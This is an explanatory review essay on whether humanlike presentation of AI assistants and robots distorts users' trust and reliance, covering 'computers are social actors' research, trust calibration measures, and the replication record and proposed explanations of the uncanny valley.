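# Does a humanlike presentation of AI distort users' trust and judgment?

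## What humanlike presentation is, and what would count as a distortion

Humanlike presentation means giving a machine features that resemble a person's, such as a name, a face, a voice, the word "I", small talk, or signs of feeling. Amazon's voice assistant has a woman's name, Alexa. Replika, an app that offers artificial companions, lets users customise a human-looking avatar. Most text chatbots have no face or voice, but they write in the first person and keep a recognisable tone and manner, which together make up a persona. Androids are the most extreme example, as they are robots whose builders try to copy the human body closely.

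People have two opposite worries about humanlike machines. One is that almost-human figures put people off, an idea that the roboticist Masahiro Mori named the uncanny valley. The other is that people take to humanlike machines too readily. They may trust a friendly assistant more than its record justifies, make mistakes by following its advice, and tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. This second worry is harder to test than it looks because it combines several effects that can occur separately.

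### Cue, attribution and behaviour

In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) criticize researchers for using "anthropomorphism" to mean both how human a robot looks and the human qualities people attribute to it. They define humanlikeness as the degree to which a design includes elements that its makers intend to mimic people, and anthropomorphism as the mental process by which a user ascribes human properties to the machine.

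Humanlike design and the perception of humanlike qualities often go together, but not always. People credit plain software with moods and intentions although nobody designed it to seem human. A robot with a carefully made face may not prompt the same response, perhaps because its features are incomplete or clash. Even when a cue works, people can interpret it differently. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot with eyes that backs off when someone walks up to it. One onlooker concludes that the robot is frightened, and another that it is being polite. An engineer who knows that the eyes are decorative may conclude neither.

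Behaviour is a third thing, separate from humanlike cues and from what users attribute to the assistant. A user may find an assistant charming and still ignore its advice, or think of it as a calculator and do whatever it recommends. An experiment that adds a face and finds that people follow more advice has linked a cue to a behaviour, but it has not shown that anyone attributed a mind to the assistant. Phillips and de Visser think attribution is probably the usual link between the two, though they offer this as a framework and not as a finding.

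*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes humanlike cues that developers add on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon, from cues that models pick up in training. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which includes accounts of human experiences such as crying at films. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources referred to behaviour that would count as anthropomorphic coming from a machine. A developer who notices such a by-product and leaves it in has still made a choice. The cues they list range from the word "my" to statements such as "I feel lonely when you're not around". Since fluent language is itself a cue, it is hard to build a text assistant with no humanlike cues, and the "machinelike" version in an experiment will tend to be just the less humanlike of two.

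Cues also seem to differ in strength. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) class faces, eye gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and humanlike or animal-like shapes as primary cues. They think any one of these is enough to trigger a social response. They class language as a weaker cue because its effect depends so much on the wording. They wrote before current chatbots existed, so the ranking may no longer hold for text.

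Users can attribute different kinds of mental capacity to an AI. Psychologists who study mind perception, the judgment that something has a mind, commonly divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Someone might credit a chess program with a good deal of agency but no experience. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) reports a related split in how 373 people answered questions about text-based agents. Perceived human-likeness divided into appearance, capacity and personality, and within capacity, answers about thinking and choosing separated from those about feeling and desiring. What people attribute also depends on the cue. Phillips and de Visser cite work in which a robot's face alone led people to credit it with feelings and a sense of right and wrong, while arms, legs and hands did more to make people believe it could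 act on the physical world.

These attributions probably have different consequences, which a single score for "humanlikeness" would hide. A user who thinks an assistant can plan may let it make a decision, while a user who thinks it can feel may confide in it or feel guilty about neglecting it.

### Why people respond socially to machines

The best-known explanation for why people treat computers socially is that they do it involuntarily. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues began running experiments which showed that people often apply the rules of human company to computers. The researchers called this "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass (1996) collected the results in *The Media Equation*. People are polite to computers, they treat a computer with a female voice differently from one with a male voice, and they can feel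 that a large face on a screen is invading their space. Reeves and Nass argued that people respond this way because only living things behaved socially for nearly all of human history, and the brain has not had time to evolve a different response.

The politeness experiment, from 1994, shows how the method worked. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks them than when a third party does. The experiment tested whether they treat a computer the same way. Students took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten of them rated the computer on that same machine, and ten on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave an average rating of 5.6 and the second 4.5. The difference was striking because the computer had so few human features. It had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" where a chatbot would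 use "I".

Nass changed his mind about whether people who treat computers socially are anthropomorphising them. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the summary of a seminar talk, Nass (1992) wrote that computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, and that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, out of overlearned habit. If the later view is right, a person can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings to hurt. That is a good reason to measure attribution and behaviour separately.

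The politeness result has not held up. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Reeves and Nass had claimed that the response was automatic and that experience should not affect it, so this counts against the strong form of their theory. Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology as a social actor while it is new to them. This is reasonable, but it is easy to sort technologies into new and old after the fact. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel and a voice-activated navigation system from 2005 as novel. There are also more mundane explanations. As Heyselaar points out, people may now assume that all computers share data, so they may have been polite in both rooms. The original experiment also had only ten people per group, so it could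 easily have exaggerated any effect.

None of this settles whether the effect applies to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* notes the failed replication but still expects the effect to apply, on the grounds that chatbots are newer and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Only experiments on chatbots can confirm that expectation.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, asked a different question, namely why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others. Their account has three factors:

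- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they reason from what comes to mind first. A face or a voice brings that knowledge to mind.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is going on around them, and explaining a puzzling thing by its "intentions" is one way to do so.
- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are readier to find it in things.

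In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the second factor in five studies and found that people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when it seemed unpredictable. On the third, Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made people more aware of their own loneliness, and those people then saw vaguely humanoid robots as more human. Presentation works mainly through the first factor. The other two depend heavily on the user and the situation, so the same persona might strongly affect a lonely person using a baffling system and barely affect a busy person using a familiar tool. The average effect across both would not be accurate for either person.

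The machine heuristic is a reason to expect humanlike cues to lower trust, whereas everything so far suggests that they should raise it, if they do anything. The heuristic is a rule of thumb about machines in general, for instance that they are accurate and are not after anyone's secrets. The communication researchers S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had people book a flight through either a human or a machine agent. Those who believed in the rule were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine than to the human. For those who did not, according to Penn State, it made no difference which agent they used.

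The rule also has an unflattering version, that machines lack the nuance for subjective judgments. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which introduces a seven-item scale for measuring the belief, lists "rigid" and "superfluous" among the labels people attach to machines, along with "expert", "efficient" and "fair". Which version people hold seems to depend partly on their view of other people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) reports that users who distrust humans tend to think better of machines. A first name and a chatty manner could *lower* such a user's trust by making the AI seem less like a machine. Theory alone therefore doesn't predict whether a humanlike cue will raise or lower trust.

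### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system. Researchers measure it with ratings or by letting people put money at risk. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, whatever the user says about trusting it. People can rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human teachers more than AI but turned to AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. The interviews show that this happens, but eight are too few to show how common it is.

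Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and how often the system is right. A user can be well calibrated by relying heavily on an excellent system or by ignoring a bad one. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured these errors directly and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Agreement rates don't reveal this either, since someone who accepts every answer will score 100% whether the system is good or bad.

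How often the user follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice are more informative measures. The gap between these two rates reflects how well the user tells good advice from bad. Their overall level reflects how ready the user is to follow any advice. A humanlike cue could change the gap, the overall level, or both.

Suppose the decisions are all yes or no, so that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. A user follows 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Then the designer gives the assistant a name and a warm voice, and both rates go up by 10 points, to 80% and 40%. The advice itself stays the same. Out of 100 decisions:

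| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 80 times, plain version | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| AI right 80 times, humanlike version | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| AI right 40 times, plain version | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| AI right 40 times, humanlike version | 32 | 36 | 68 |

The user makes six more correct decisions with the better AI and two fewer with the worse one. Their ability to tell good advice from bad stays the same throughout, with a 40-point gap between how often they follow each. Only their readiness to follow advice changed, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. The same assistant may well be right 80% of the time on one topic and 40% on another, while using the same warm tone for both.

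*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell signal from noise, to separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general reluctance to take advice. *H* is the rate of following right advice, *F* is the rate of following wrong advice, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The ability to tell right advice from wrong is then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the general reluctance to take advice is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. In the example, *d′* barely changes (1.05 to 1.09), while *c* falls from 0 to −0.29, which means a greater willingness to follow advice, whether right or wrong.

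Advice can only correct or mislead people who would have answered differently without it. Berger and colleagues therefore counted how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. They pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. But in about 21 of every 100 cases the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and in 13 the reverse was true. So where the advice could make a difference, the AI was right only about 62% of the time. People took the right advice in 34% of those cases and the wrong advice in 20%.

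If the imaginary persona raised both of those rates by 10 points, people would gain about 2.1 correct decisions per hundred and lose about 1.3. Their decisions would improve slightly overall because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling when it was right. In the model that Berger and colleagues use, which treats the person's errors and the AI's as independent, an equal rise in both rates improves decisions overall exactly when the AI is more accurate than the person is alone.

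This gives two tests. First, a rise in trust is a distortion only if it does not follow a rise in accuracy. If a friendlier assistant also gives better answers, people may trust it more because they have noticed the improvement. But if only the name and voice are new, the extra trust has no basis. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not object to trust that matches a system's real ability, but think it less appropriate for developers to encourage trust that comes from feelings of closeness.

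Second, the distortion does harm when the extra wrong advice it leads people to follow causes more mistakes than the extra right advice prevents. A persona can fail the first test and still do no harm by the second, which is plausible given how little good advice people took in the pooled datasets. But the second test counts all mistakes equally. A missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, for example, so a small rise in missed cancers could outweigh a larger drop in needless biopsies.

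An experiment that reports only trust ratings can address the first test but not the second. For the second, researchers must know the right answers and show people both right and wrong advice. Ideally, they also record each person's answer before showing the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could revise. Twenty of the 22 relied on novices, many of them working on tasks they knew nothing about. A doctor or a lawyer might respond to the same assistant quite differently.

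## How well the uncanny valley has replicated

The idea that almost-human figures put people off comes from a short essay that Masahiro Mori published in an obscure Japanese journal in 1970, when he was a robotics professor in Tokyo. Mori ran no experiment. He drew a graph from his own impressions, with a figure's likeness to a human on the horizontal axis and the viewer's feeling towards it on the vertical axis, and he placed familiar objects along the curve. Mori (2012), in *The Uncanny Valley*, the first English translation that he authorised, makes four claims that an experiment can test:

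- The rise: people warm to robots as these become more humanlike. An industrial arm inspires almost no affection, while children grow attached to a toy robot with a face and limbs.
- The fall: close to full likeness, the warmth drops sharply and turns negative. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand with veins and fingerprints, which passes for real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip.
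- The second rise: the warmth returns as the likeness becomes complete. A healthy person stands at the top.
- Movement: it makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. Mori mentions a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that smiled with 29 pairs of artificial muscles. At half speed, the smile turned creepy.

He advised designers to stop at the first peak and build attractive machines that nobody would mistake for people.

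### The trouble with the vertical axis

To test the uncanny valley, researchers have to decide what its vertical axis measures. Mori called it *shinwakan*, a word he coined. *No Place for Robots*, an article on Mori's essay, translates it literally as "familiar feeling". An early English version used "familiarity", and the 2012 translators chose "affinity". Experimenters have also asked about likability, warmth, comfort and pleasantness, or have measured eeriness and reversed the scale.

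These measures can give different results. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* that familiarity does not fit Mori's graph, because the curve goes below zero and nothing can be less familiar than something completely new. A viewer can feel warmly towards the conductor in *The Polar Express*, a computer-animated film from 2004, and still find the animation uncanny. An ugly or hostile face can also score badly on likability without being eerie. A dip in liking is therefore a real finding, but it may not reflect the feeling that Mori described.

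The horizontal axis, human likeness, is also loosely defined. Mori used the term both for a figure's physical features and for how human it seems to the viewer. Diel and colleagues count ten ways experimenters have varied it. Some use photographs of existing robots, while others distort a face or blend one picture into another in small steps (morphing), such as a robot's face into a person's.

### What the pooled studies show

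*Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) reports that more than two-thirds of uncanny valley studies have found the effect. This tally doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it omits unpublished studies. Meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, can do better, and two teams each published one in 2022.

Diel and colleagues pooled 72 studies that had statistically tested an uncanny valley hypothesis. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The pooled effect was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22) without two extreme results that went strongly the other way, and 0.95 with them.

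That average covers very different experiments. Sampling error accounted for only about 1% of the variation among the results, and the rest came from real differences between and within papers. Distorted faces gave the largest effect, 1.46, but distortions such as moving someone's eyes apart are a questionable way to vary how human a face looks. The effect was 1.20 for pictures of existing robots, characters and people, and 0.94 for morphs.

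The overall figure is also probably too high. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a pattern called funnel asymmetry. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so when small studies are published, their estimates tend to be too high. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, about a quarter of the total, the remaining asymmetry was just short of significant and the pooled effect fell to 0.68.

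They also had to exclude 26 otherwise eligible studies because the papers gave too little information to calculate an effect, mainly for results that were not significant. If all 26 had found an effect of exactly zero, a crude average across all 98 studies would be about 0.5, compared with 0.68 for the 72 included.

Bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If there were no effect, significant p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas with a real effect they would cluster near zero. Of the 213 significant results, 207 had a p-value of 0.025 or less. The studies clearly detected an effect, but it may not have been valley-shaped.

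If the uncanny valley exists, people should like an android less than both a plainly mechanical robot and a person. Diel and colleagues found an average effect of 1.34 for the comparison with a person, but only 0.64 for the comparison with a mechanical robot.

An uncanny valley requires people to like an android less than both a mechanical robot and a person. Ratings of 50 out of 100 for the robot, 20 for the android and 80 for the person would show one. Ratings of 30, 45 and 80 would not, because liking rises at each step, even though the android still scores far below the person. Comparing only the android and the person therefore shows just that people prefer people to androids, and they have many reasons for this besides eeriness.

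Diel and colleagues are wary of reading the larger number as support for Mori's graph. The human side came out strongest, and the nonhuman side weakest, on positive ratings such as "likable" and "pleasant". They think such ratings are a poor measure of the uncanny valley, because people are rated higher on them than almost anything artificial. This preference for humans could also have produced many of the very small p-values. For 93 of the 249 effects, they could not separate the two sides, usually because the papers had not reported the averages.

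The most important estimate is 0.64, with a respectable confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.86. The bias towards large effects in small studies presumably inflates this estimate as well.

Another weakness is that pictures of existing robots and people differ in lighting, expression and camera angle as well as in human likeness. Only three studies had standardised their pictures, and their pooled effect was 0.82, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.77. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not significant, but it also includes 1.20, the effect for such pictures in general. Three studies are too few to tell whether standardising the pictures removes the effect.

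Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, looked for studies that had shown people a real robot, in person or in pictures or video, and had measured both its human likeness and its likeability with the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales that usually run from 1 to 5. They found 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 ratings of robots. The studies did not have to be about the uncanny valley, so the researchers who ran them had less reason to withhold results that failed to show one.

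The weakness of this collection is its narrow range. Average ratings of human likeness ran from 1.20 to 4.14, and hardly any robot scored above 3.5. A third of the ratings were of a single model, the small humanoid NAO. People also liked most of the robots. The lowest average likeability rating was 2.63, and the median was 3.92. Laboratories seem to use mostly the kind of robot that Mori advised designers to build.

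Mara and colleagues fitted a cubic equation, which is the simplest polynomial that can rise, fall and rise again. With *x* as the rating for human likeness:

likeability = 8.94 − 6.19*x* + 2.28*x*² − 0.25*x*³

For *x* = 2, this gives 8.94 − 12.38 + 9.12 − 2.00 = 3.68. The other whole numbers on the scale work the same way:

| Human likeness | Likeability from the equation | Robots in the data |
|---|---|---|
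| 1 | 4.8 | None below 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.7 | Many |
| 3 | 4.1 | Many |
| 4 | 4.7 | Hardly any above 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.7 | None above 4.14 |

Likeability climbs by about a point between 2 and 4, which fits Mori's rise. The curve is steepest around 3 and almost flat at 4. (Mara and colleagues rounded the coefficients to two decimals, so the values at the upper end could be off by several tenths.)

The equation turns downwards beyond 4, where there are no robots to support what looks like the start of the valley. Any cubic whose cubed term is negative eventually turns down, whatever the data. The equation also gives the highest value in the table at 1, where there are no robots either. That would implausibly make industrial arms the most likeable, which is a good reason not to trust the curve outside the range of the data. Mara and colleagues conclude that their data can neither confirm nor reject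 the fall. Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in likeability.

### Photographs of real robots

A better test needs to cover the whole range of human likeness. For *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, Mathur and Reichling (2016) collected photographs of the faces of 80 existing robots, from bare machinery to faces that could pass for human. Liking rose with human likeness, then dropped sharply, and recovered only for robots that were almost indistinguishable from people. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”* describes a second experiment, which also found the valley using six faces that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked.

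Mathur and Reichling also measured trust with an investment game. For each robot, the participant received imaginary money and decided how much to send to the robot. The experimenter would triple the amount sent, and the robot would then choose how much to give back. Participants expected a real bonus if they played well, so they had a reason to send money only to robots they thought would return it.

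Participants sent less money to the robots in the valley. But this dip was shallower than the dip in how much they liked the robots, and it varied with the robot's facial expression. In the paper's highlights, which MindBlog (2015) reproduces, the claim is only that the valley "may subtly alter" how people trust robots. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, the effect on the money sent is not significant.

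An eerie face might therefore make people slightly less willing to depend on a robot, but the evidence is weak. The game also cannot show whether their reluctance was a mistake, because participants had little information besides a face and no record of the robot's behaviour on which to base their trust. Diel and colleagues also note Mathur and Reichling's concern about their own game, that players may only have been acting as if the robot had intentions.

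The dip in liking has replicated in later studies of real robot faces. *Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020), a mouse-tracking study with 182 robot and human faces, found a clear valley. It was closer to the mechanical end of the scale than Mori had drawn it, and people moderately disliked even the robots at the peak before the valley.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, used 99 robot faces from that collection and left out the human ones. In the first experiment, 207 people rated how humanlike each robot looked, from −100 to 100, and how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with. Liking peaked at a human likeness of about −60, fell to its lowest point at about 10, then rose again. The liking scores for individual robots correlated closely with those from the earlier study, at 0.88.

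Because the set contained no human faces, a general preference for people cannot explain this curve. However, the question about liking mixed creepiness with unpleasantness, so the ratings cannot separate eeriness from ordinary dislike.

Yamaguchi then looked for the valley without asking people how they felt. In an affective priming task, 61 people saw the faces of 50 of the robots. Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a word such as "happy" or "agony", which participants classified as positive or negative by pressing a key. If a face makes people quicker and more accurate with positive words than with negative ones, they have presumably reacted well to it. Both speed and errors showed a valley, with its lowest point at a human likeness of between 20 and 40.

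The other test was a version of the implicit association test (IAT). Participants used the same key for robot faces and positive words in some blocks, and for robot faces and negative words in others. This time a valley appeared in the errors but not in response speed, the usual IAT measure. The 54 participants each saw every face eight times, which gives about 430 trials per face, and they pressed the wrong key on about 2% of trials. That leaves roughly nine errors per face, which is very few for estimating a curve with several bends. The priming result is more convincing.

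This research is limited because the studies reuse many of the same pictures. Mathur and colleagues started their 2020 collection with the 80 faces from 2016, and Yamaguchi's faces came from the 2020 collection. Tu and colleagues (2020) also used the 2016 faces and found a valley in younger adults but not in older ones, so Yamaguchi recruited nobody over 40 for the ratings. Together, these studies are good evidence that different groups of young adults react to these robots in the same way, but weaker evidence about robots in general. Yamaguchi acknowledges that the kinds of robots engineers happen to build could bias the sample.

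Their results are also hard to reconcile with the curve from Mara and colleagues. A human likeness of 10 on Yamaguchi's scale corresponds to about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Mara and colleagues had plenty of robots around that point, and likeability was rising there rather than reaching a minimum. The scales may not be comparable, because people judge human likeness relative to whatever else they are looking at. When Mathur and colleagues mixed human faces with the robots, participants kept the upper half of the scale mostly for the humans, whereas Yamaguchi's participants spread the same robots over the whole range. Or the robots in laboratories may look friendlier than the ones in photographs from the internet. Either way, a lack of robots in the valley can explain Mara and colleagues' curve only if the valley lies at a higher human likeness than Yamaguchi found.

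Mara and colleagues mention that Kim and colleagues (2020), who also used pictures or video of existing robots, found an additional valley elsewhere on the scale. Yamaguchi's ratings offer a partial check. A curve that rises and then passes through two valleys has four turning points, so a polynomial must be at least fifth-degree to produce it. Yamaguchi's fifth-degree curve fitted no better than the fourth-degree one. This counts against a second valley in that set of faces, though a different set might contain one.

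### Morphs and virtual faces

Artificial pictures give researchers more control than photographs, but the results have been less consistent. Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of the uncanny valley effect*, ran six studies with 1,343 people in total. They wanted reliably uncanny pictures for research on decision-making, and turned to replication when the pictures they had borrowed did not seem to produce the effect.

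Those pictures came from a 2015 study by Ferrey and colleagues and showed a computer-generated human, a robot and two morphs between them. Palomäki and colleagues set up a laboratory in a public library in Espoo, Finland, where each participant rated one picture on qualities such as "creepy", "friendly" and "disgusting". In the first study, with 221 people, the morphs were rated more disgusting and less friendly than the human and the robot, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the second study, with 172 people, the morphs were rated scarier and creepier, and these differences remained significant after correction. The second study did not find a valley for disgust or friendliness.

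Palomäki and colleagues then switched to photographs of a man and four robots, choosing the robots from a collection that earlier researchers had sorted by uncanniness. This time they found a valley on every quality they asked about, both among 125 people in Finland and among 260 Americans online. Another set showed Honda's robot Asimo, the robot Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, Sonny with George Clooney's face, and a real man. It produced a valley on most of the qualities in both countries.

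Palomäki and colleagues conclude that photorealistic pictures produce the effect more reliably than computer-generated morphs. That may be right, but their studies that found the effect were partly circular. They chose the uncanny robot because people had already found it uncanny, and their statistical test largely compared that one robot with the average of the other pictures. The result shows that some pictures reliably unsettle people, but not that the robot's degree of human likeness was the reason.

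Other studies have found the effect with morphs, so Palomäki and colleagues' failure with the borrowed ones doesn't discredit morphing in general. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* reports two experiments with morphs, on 226 and 336 people, that both confirmed the effect. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, 36 of the 44 effects from morphs were significant. The record may be mixed because people in many morphing studies see the whole series and can compare the pictures, whereas Palomäki and colleagues showed each person only one. If the effect depends on such comparisons, it may matter less outside the laboratory, where people usually meet one robot or avatar at a time.

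Morphing can also produce oddities unrelated to human likeness, such as half-transparent features or a second nose. *Virtual Faces Evoke Only a Weak Uncanny Valley Effect* (Kätsyri, de Gelder and Takala, 2019) used matched images of painted and computer-generated virtual faces that ranged from artificial to realistic. Its three experiments found little sign of a valley. The main pattern was an "uncanny slope", in which affinity increased with human likeness.

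In defence of the valley, Diel and colleagues observe that the morphing studies that found no valley used similar faces at both ends, such as a person and a matching avatar. Even the least human picture had human proportions, so the whole series may have been to the right of the valley's lowest point, where Mori's curve also slopes upwards. Mathur and colleagues make much the same argument about studies with a narrow range of figures.

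The reply is plausible for virtual faces, but it does not cover the morphs in Palomäki's studies, which ran from a robot to a human. It also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. If liking rises steadily, a defender can suggest that the figures were all too human to show the fall, or, as with the robots in Mara's meta-analysis, that they were not human enough. Researchers could avoid this problem by stating in advance where the valley lies and then using figures from both sides of it. Its position is hard to state in advance because the reported position has so far depended on which figures people rate together.

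### Which parts hold, and for which figures

The rise has the broadest support. It appears both in the pooled ratings of real robots and in the photographs of robot faces.

The fall holds up well for photographs of existing robots' faces, at least among young adults and for the sets of faces researchers have tried. It is less dependable for morphs between robots and people, and weak or absent for virtual faces that already have human proportions. Mori's own example of a prosthetic hand also has some support. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites work by Poliakoff and colleagues in which people found pictures of moderately humanlike prosthetic hands the eeriest. The effect doesn't seem to need a human figure, since four studies of artificial or altered animals gave an average g of 1.94, larger than for any of the techniques above.

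Few studies have tested the uncanny valley in person. Diel and colleagues found only one suitable paper in which people encountered actual robots, and its effect was not significant. In a 2009 experiment, Bartneck and colleagues found no significant difference between people's liking for a man and their liking for an android built to look like him. Avoidance is hard to interpret. In some experiments people could cut short their time with a figure, but Diel and colleagues note that boredom affected this more than finding the figure unnerving did.

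If the second rise means only that people like real people more than androids, it is close to certain, despite Bartneck's result. Whether an artificial figure can climb out of the valley is less certain. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, reads Mori as believing that androids can never become indistinguishable from people, in which case only real people are on the second peak. But liking rose again for the most humanlike robots in both the 2016 photographs and Yamaguchi's, so a figure may not have to be perfect to escape. Researchers can now test this more directly with AI-generated faces that pass as real.

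There is little evidence that movement deepens the valley. Mara and colleagues found that people rated static robots as 0.35 points less humanlike than moving ones, but no less likable, and that movement did not change the shape of the curve. They therefore reject Mori's claim about movement, but that conclusion seems too strong. Only 19 of their 131 results came from static robots, and the people coding the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. More importantly, Mori thought movement would matter most at the bottom of the valley, and Mara and colleagues acknowledge that their robots were not humanlike enough to reach it. A fair test would need a near-human android that people rate both at rest and in motion.

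## Category conflict and mismatched features as explanations

Photographs of some humanlike robots reliably put people off, but Mori's curve does not explain why. Most experiments on the cause have tested two ideas. People may feel uneasy because they cannot decide whether a figure is human, or because its features clash or look wrong for a person. These ideas are hard to test separately, because a half-human face is often difficult to classify and also has features that clash.

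### Difficulty in deciding what a figure is

The categorization account is older than Mori's essay. In 1906, the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch linked the uncanny to doubt about what a thing is, for instance whether it is alive. The modern version has three steps:

1. A face near the boundary between robots and humans activates both categories in the viewer's mind.
2. The categories compete, so the viewer hesitates and takes longer to choose.
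3. To settle the matter, the mind has to suppress one of the candidates. People find this conflict unpleasant, and they experience the unpleasantness as eeriness.

If this is right, the eeriest faces should be the hardest to classify. Dislike should peak at the category boundary, where half of people say "human" and half say "robot".

Three teams that morphed pictures in small steps reported results that support the category-conflict account. Yamada and colleagues (2013) blended a cartoon face into a human one, and people least liked the blends they were slowest to classify. Burleigh and colleagues (2013) turned a goat-like computer-generated face into a human one, and people found the faces in between the eeriest. Ferrey and colleagues (2015) proposed that suppressing a category causes the discomfort. Palomäki's team later used their morphs and got mixed results.

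In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) did not accept the studies by Yamada and Burleigh as support. Yamada's team had used only one pair of faces, which looked very different, so the blends in the middle probably had the most visible flaws. Two participants volunteered that they had judged the pictures by how much "morphing noise" they could see. Burleigh's team had not tested where the category boundary lay, and did not find the effect when they varied human likeness in several other ways.

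Cheetham, Suter and Jancke (2014), in *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley*, took more care to avoid such flaws. They matched eight photographs of men with eight avatars, hid the hair and ears, and blended each pair in 11 steps. In their first experiment, 49 people took an average of 1,348 milliseconds to classify the most ambiguous faces, compared with 898 for clear avatars and 1,073 for clear humans. People therefore do hesitate over ambiguous faces, which is the second step of the account.

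The unease did not appear in a second experiment, in which 49 other people rated the faces from 1 (very strange) to 5 (very familiar). Avatars averaged 1.9, ambiguous faces 3.0 and human faces 3.7, with no dip at the boundary. Cheetham and colleagues also tested how well each person could tell neighbouring faces in a series apart. People who found this hardest for the ambiguous faces tended to rate those faces as more familiar (the correlation between skill and familiarity was −0.49). The researchers suggested that "happy valley" would be a better name than "uncanny valley".

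The categorization account gets less help from the usual defence of the uncanny valley, which is that such avatars are already too humanlike to show the fall in liking. Cheetham and colleagues used faces that ranged well to either side of the boundary between avatar and human, so if doubt about whether a face is human causes unease, the faces near that boundary should have caused it. A better objection is that they asked about familiarity, which is a poor measure of eeriness.

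### Where confusion and dislike peak

Mathur and colleagues ran the most thorough test, comparing where confusion peaks with where dislike peaks. They used photographs of 122 robots and 60 people. To fill the gap near the human end of the scale, they included some people who looked slightly artificial because of heavy make-up or unusually symmetrical features.

The study included 358 people at six universities and colleges in four countries. Each participant saw the faces one at a time and quickly clicked a "robot" button on one side of the screen or a "human" button on the other. Someone who is sure moves the mouse almost straight to their chosen button, while someone drawn to both answers tends to swerve or turn back. The main measures of confusion were the number of sideways reversals, the furthest distance from a straight path, and the area between the straight path and the actual one.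 The same people rated how human the faces looked and how much they liked them in separate sessions about a week apart, which made one judgment less likely to affect another.

These are the estimated positions on the scale of human likeness, from −100 to 100:

| What happens | Human likeness |
|---|---|
| People like the faces least | −23.6 |
| The mouse reverses most often | 34.3 |
| Half of people choose "human" | 42.5 |
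| People like the faces most | 93.2 |
| The mouse strays furthest from a straight path | 95.3 |

People almost always classified the most disliked faces as robots, so uncertainty about how to classify them can hardly explain the dislike. Faces near the category boundary were not disliked on average. By two of the three main measures, the most confusing faces were close to the ones people liked best.

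Mathur and colleagues also estimated how much of the relationship between human likeness and liking could be due to confusion. Their estimates for the three main measures were low, from −2% to 8%, but the confidence intervals were wide. The interval for the area measure ran from −6% to 48%, so confusion could still make a moderate contribution.

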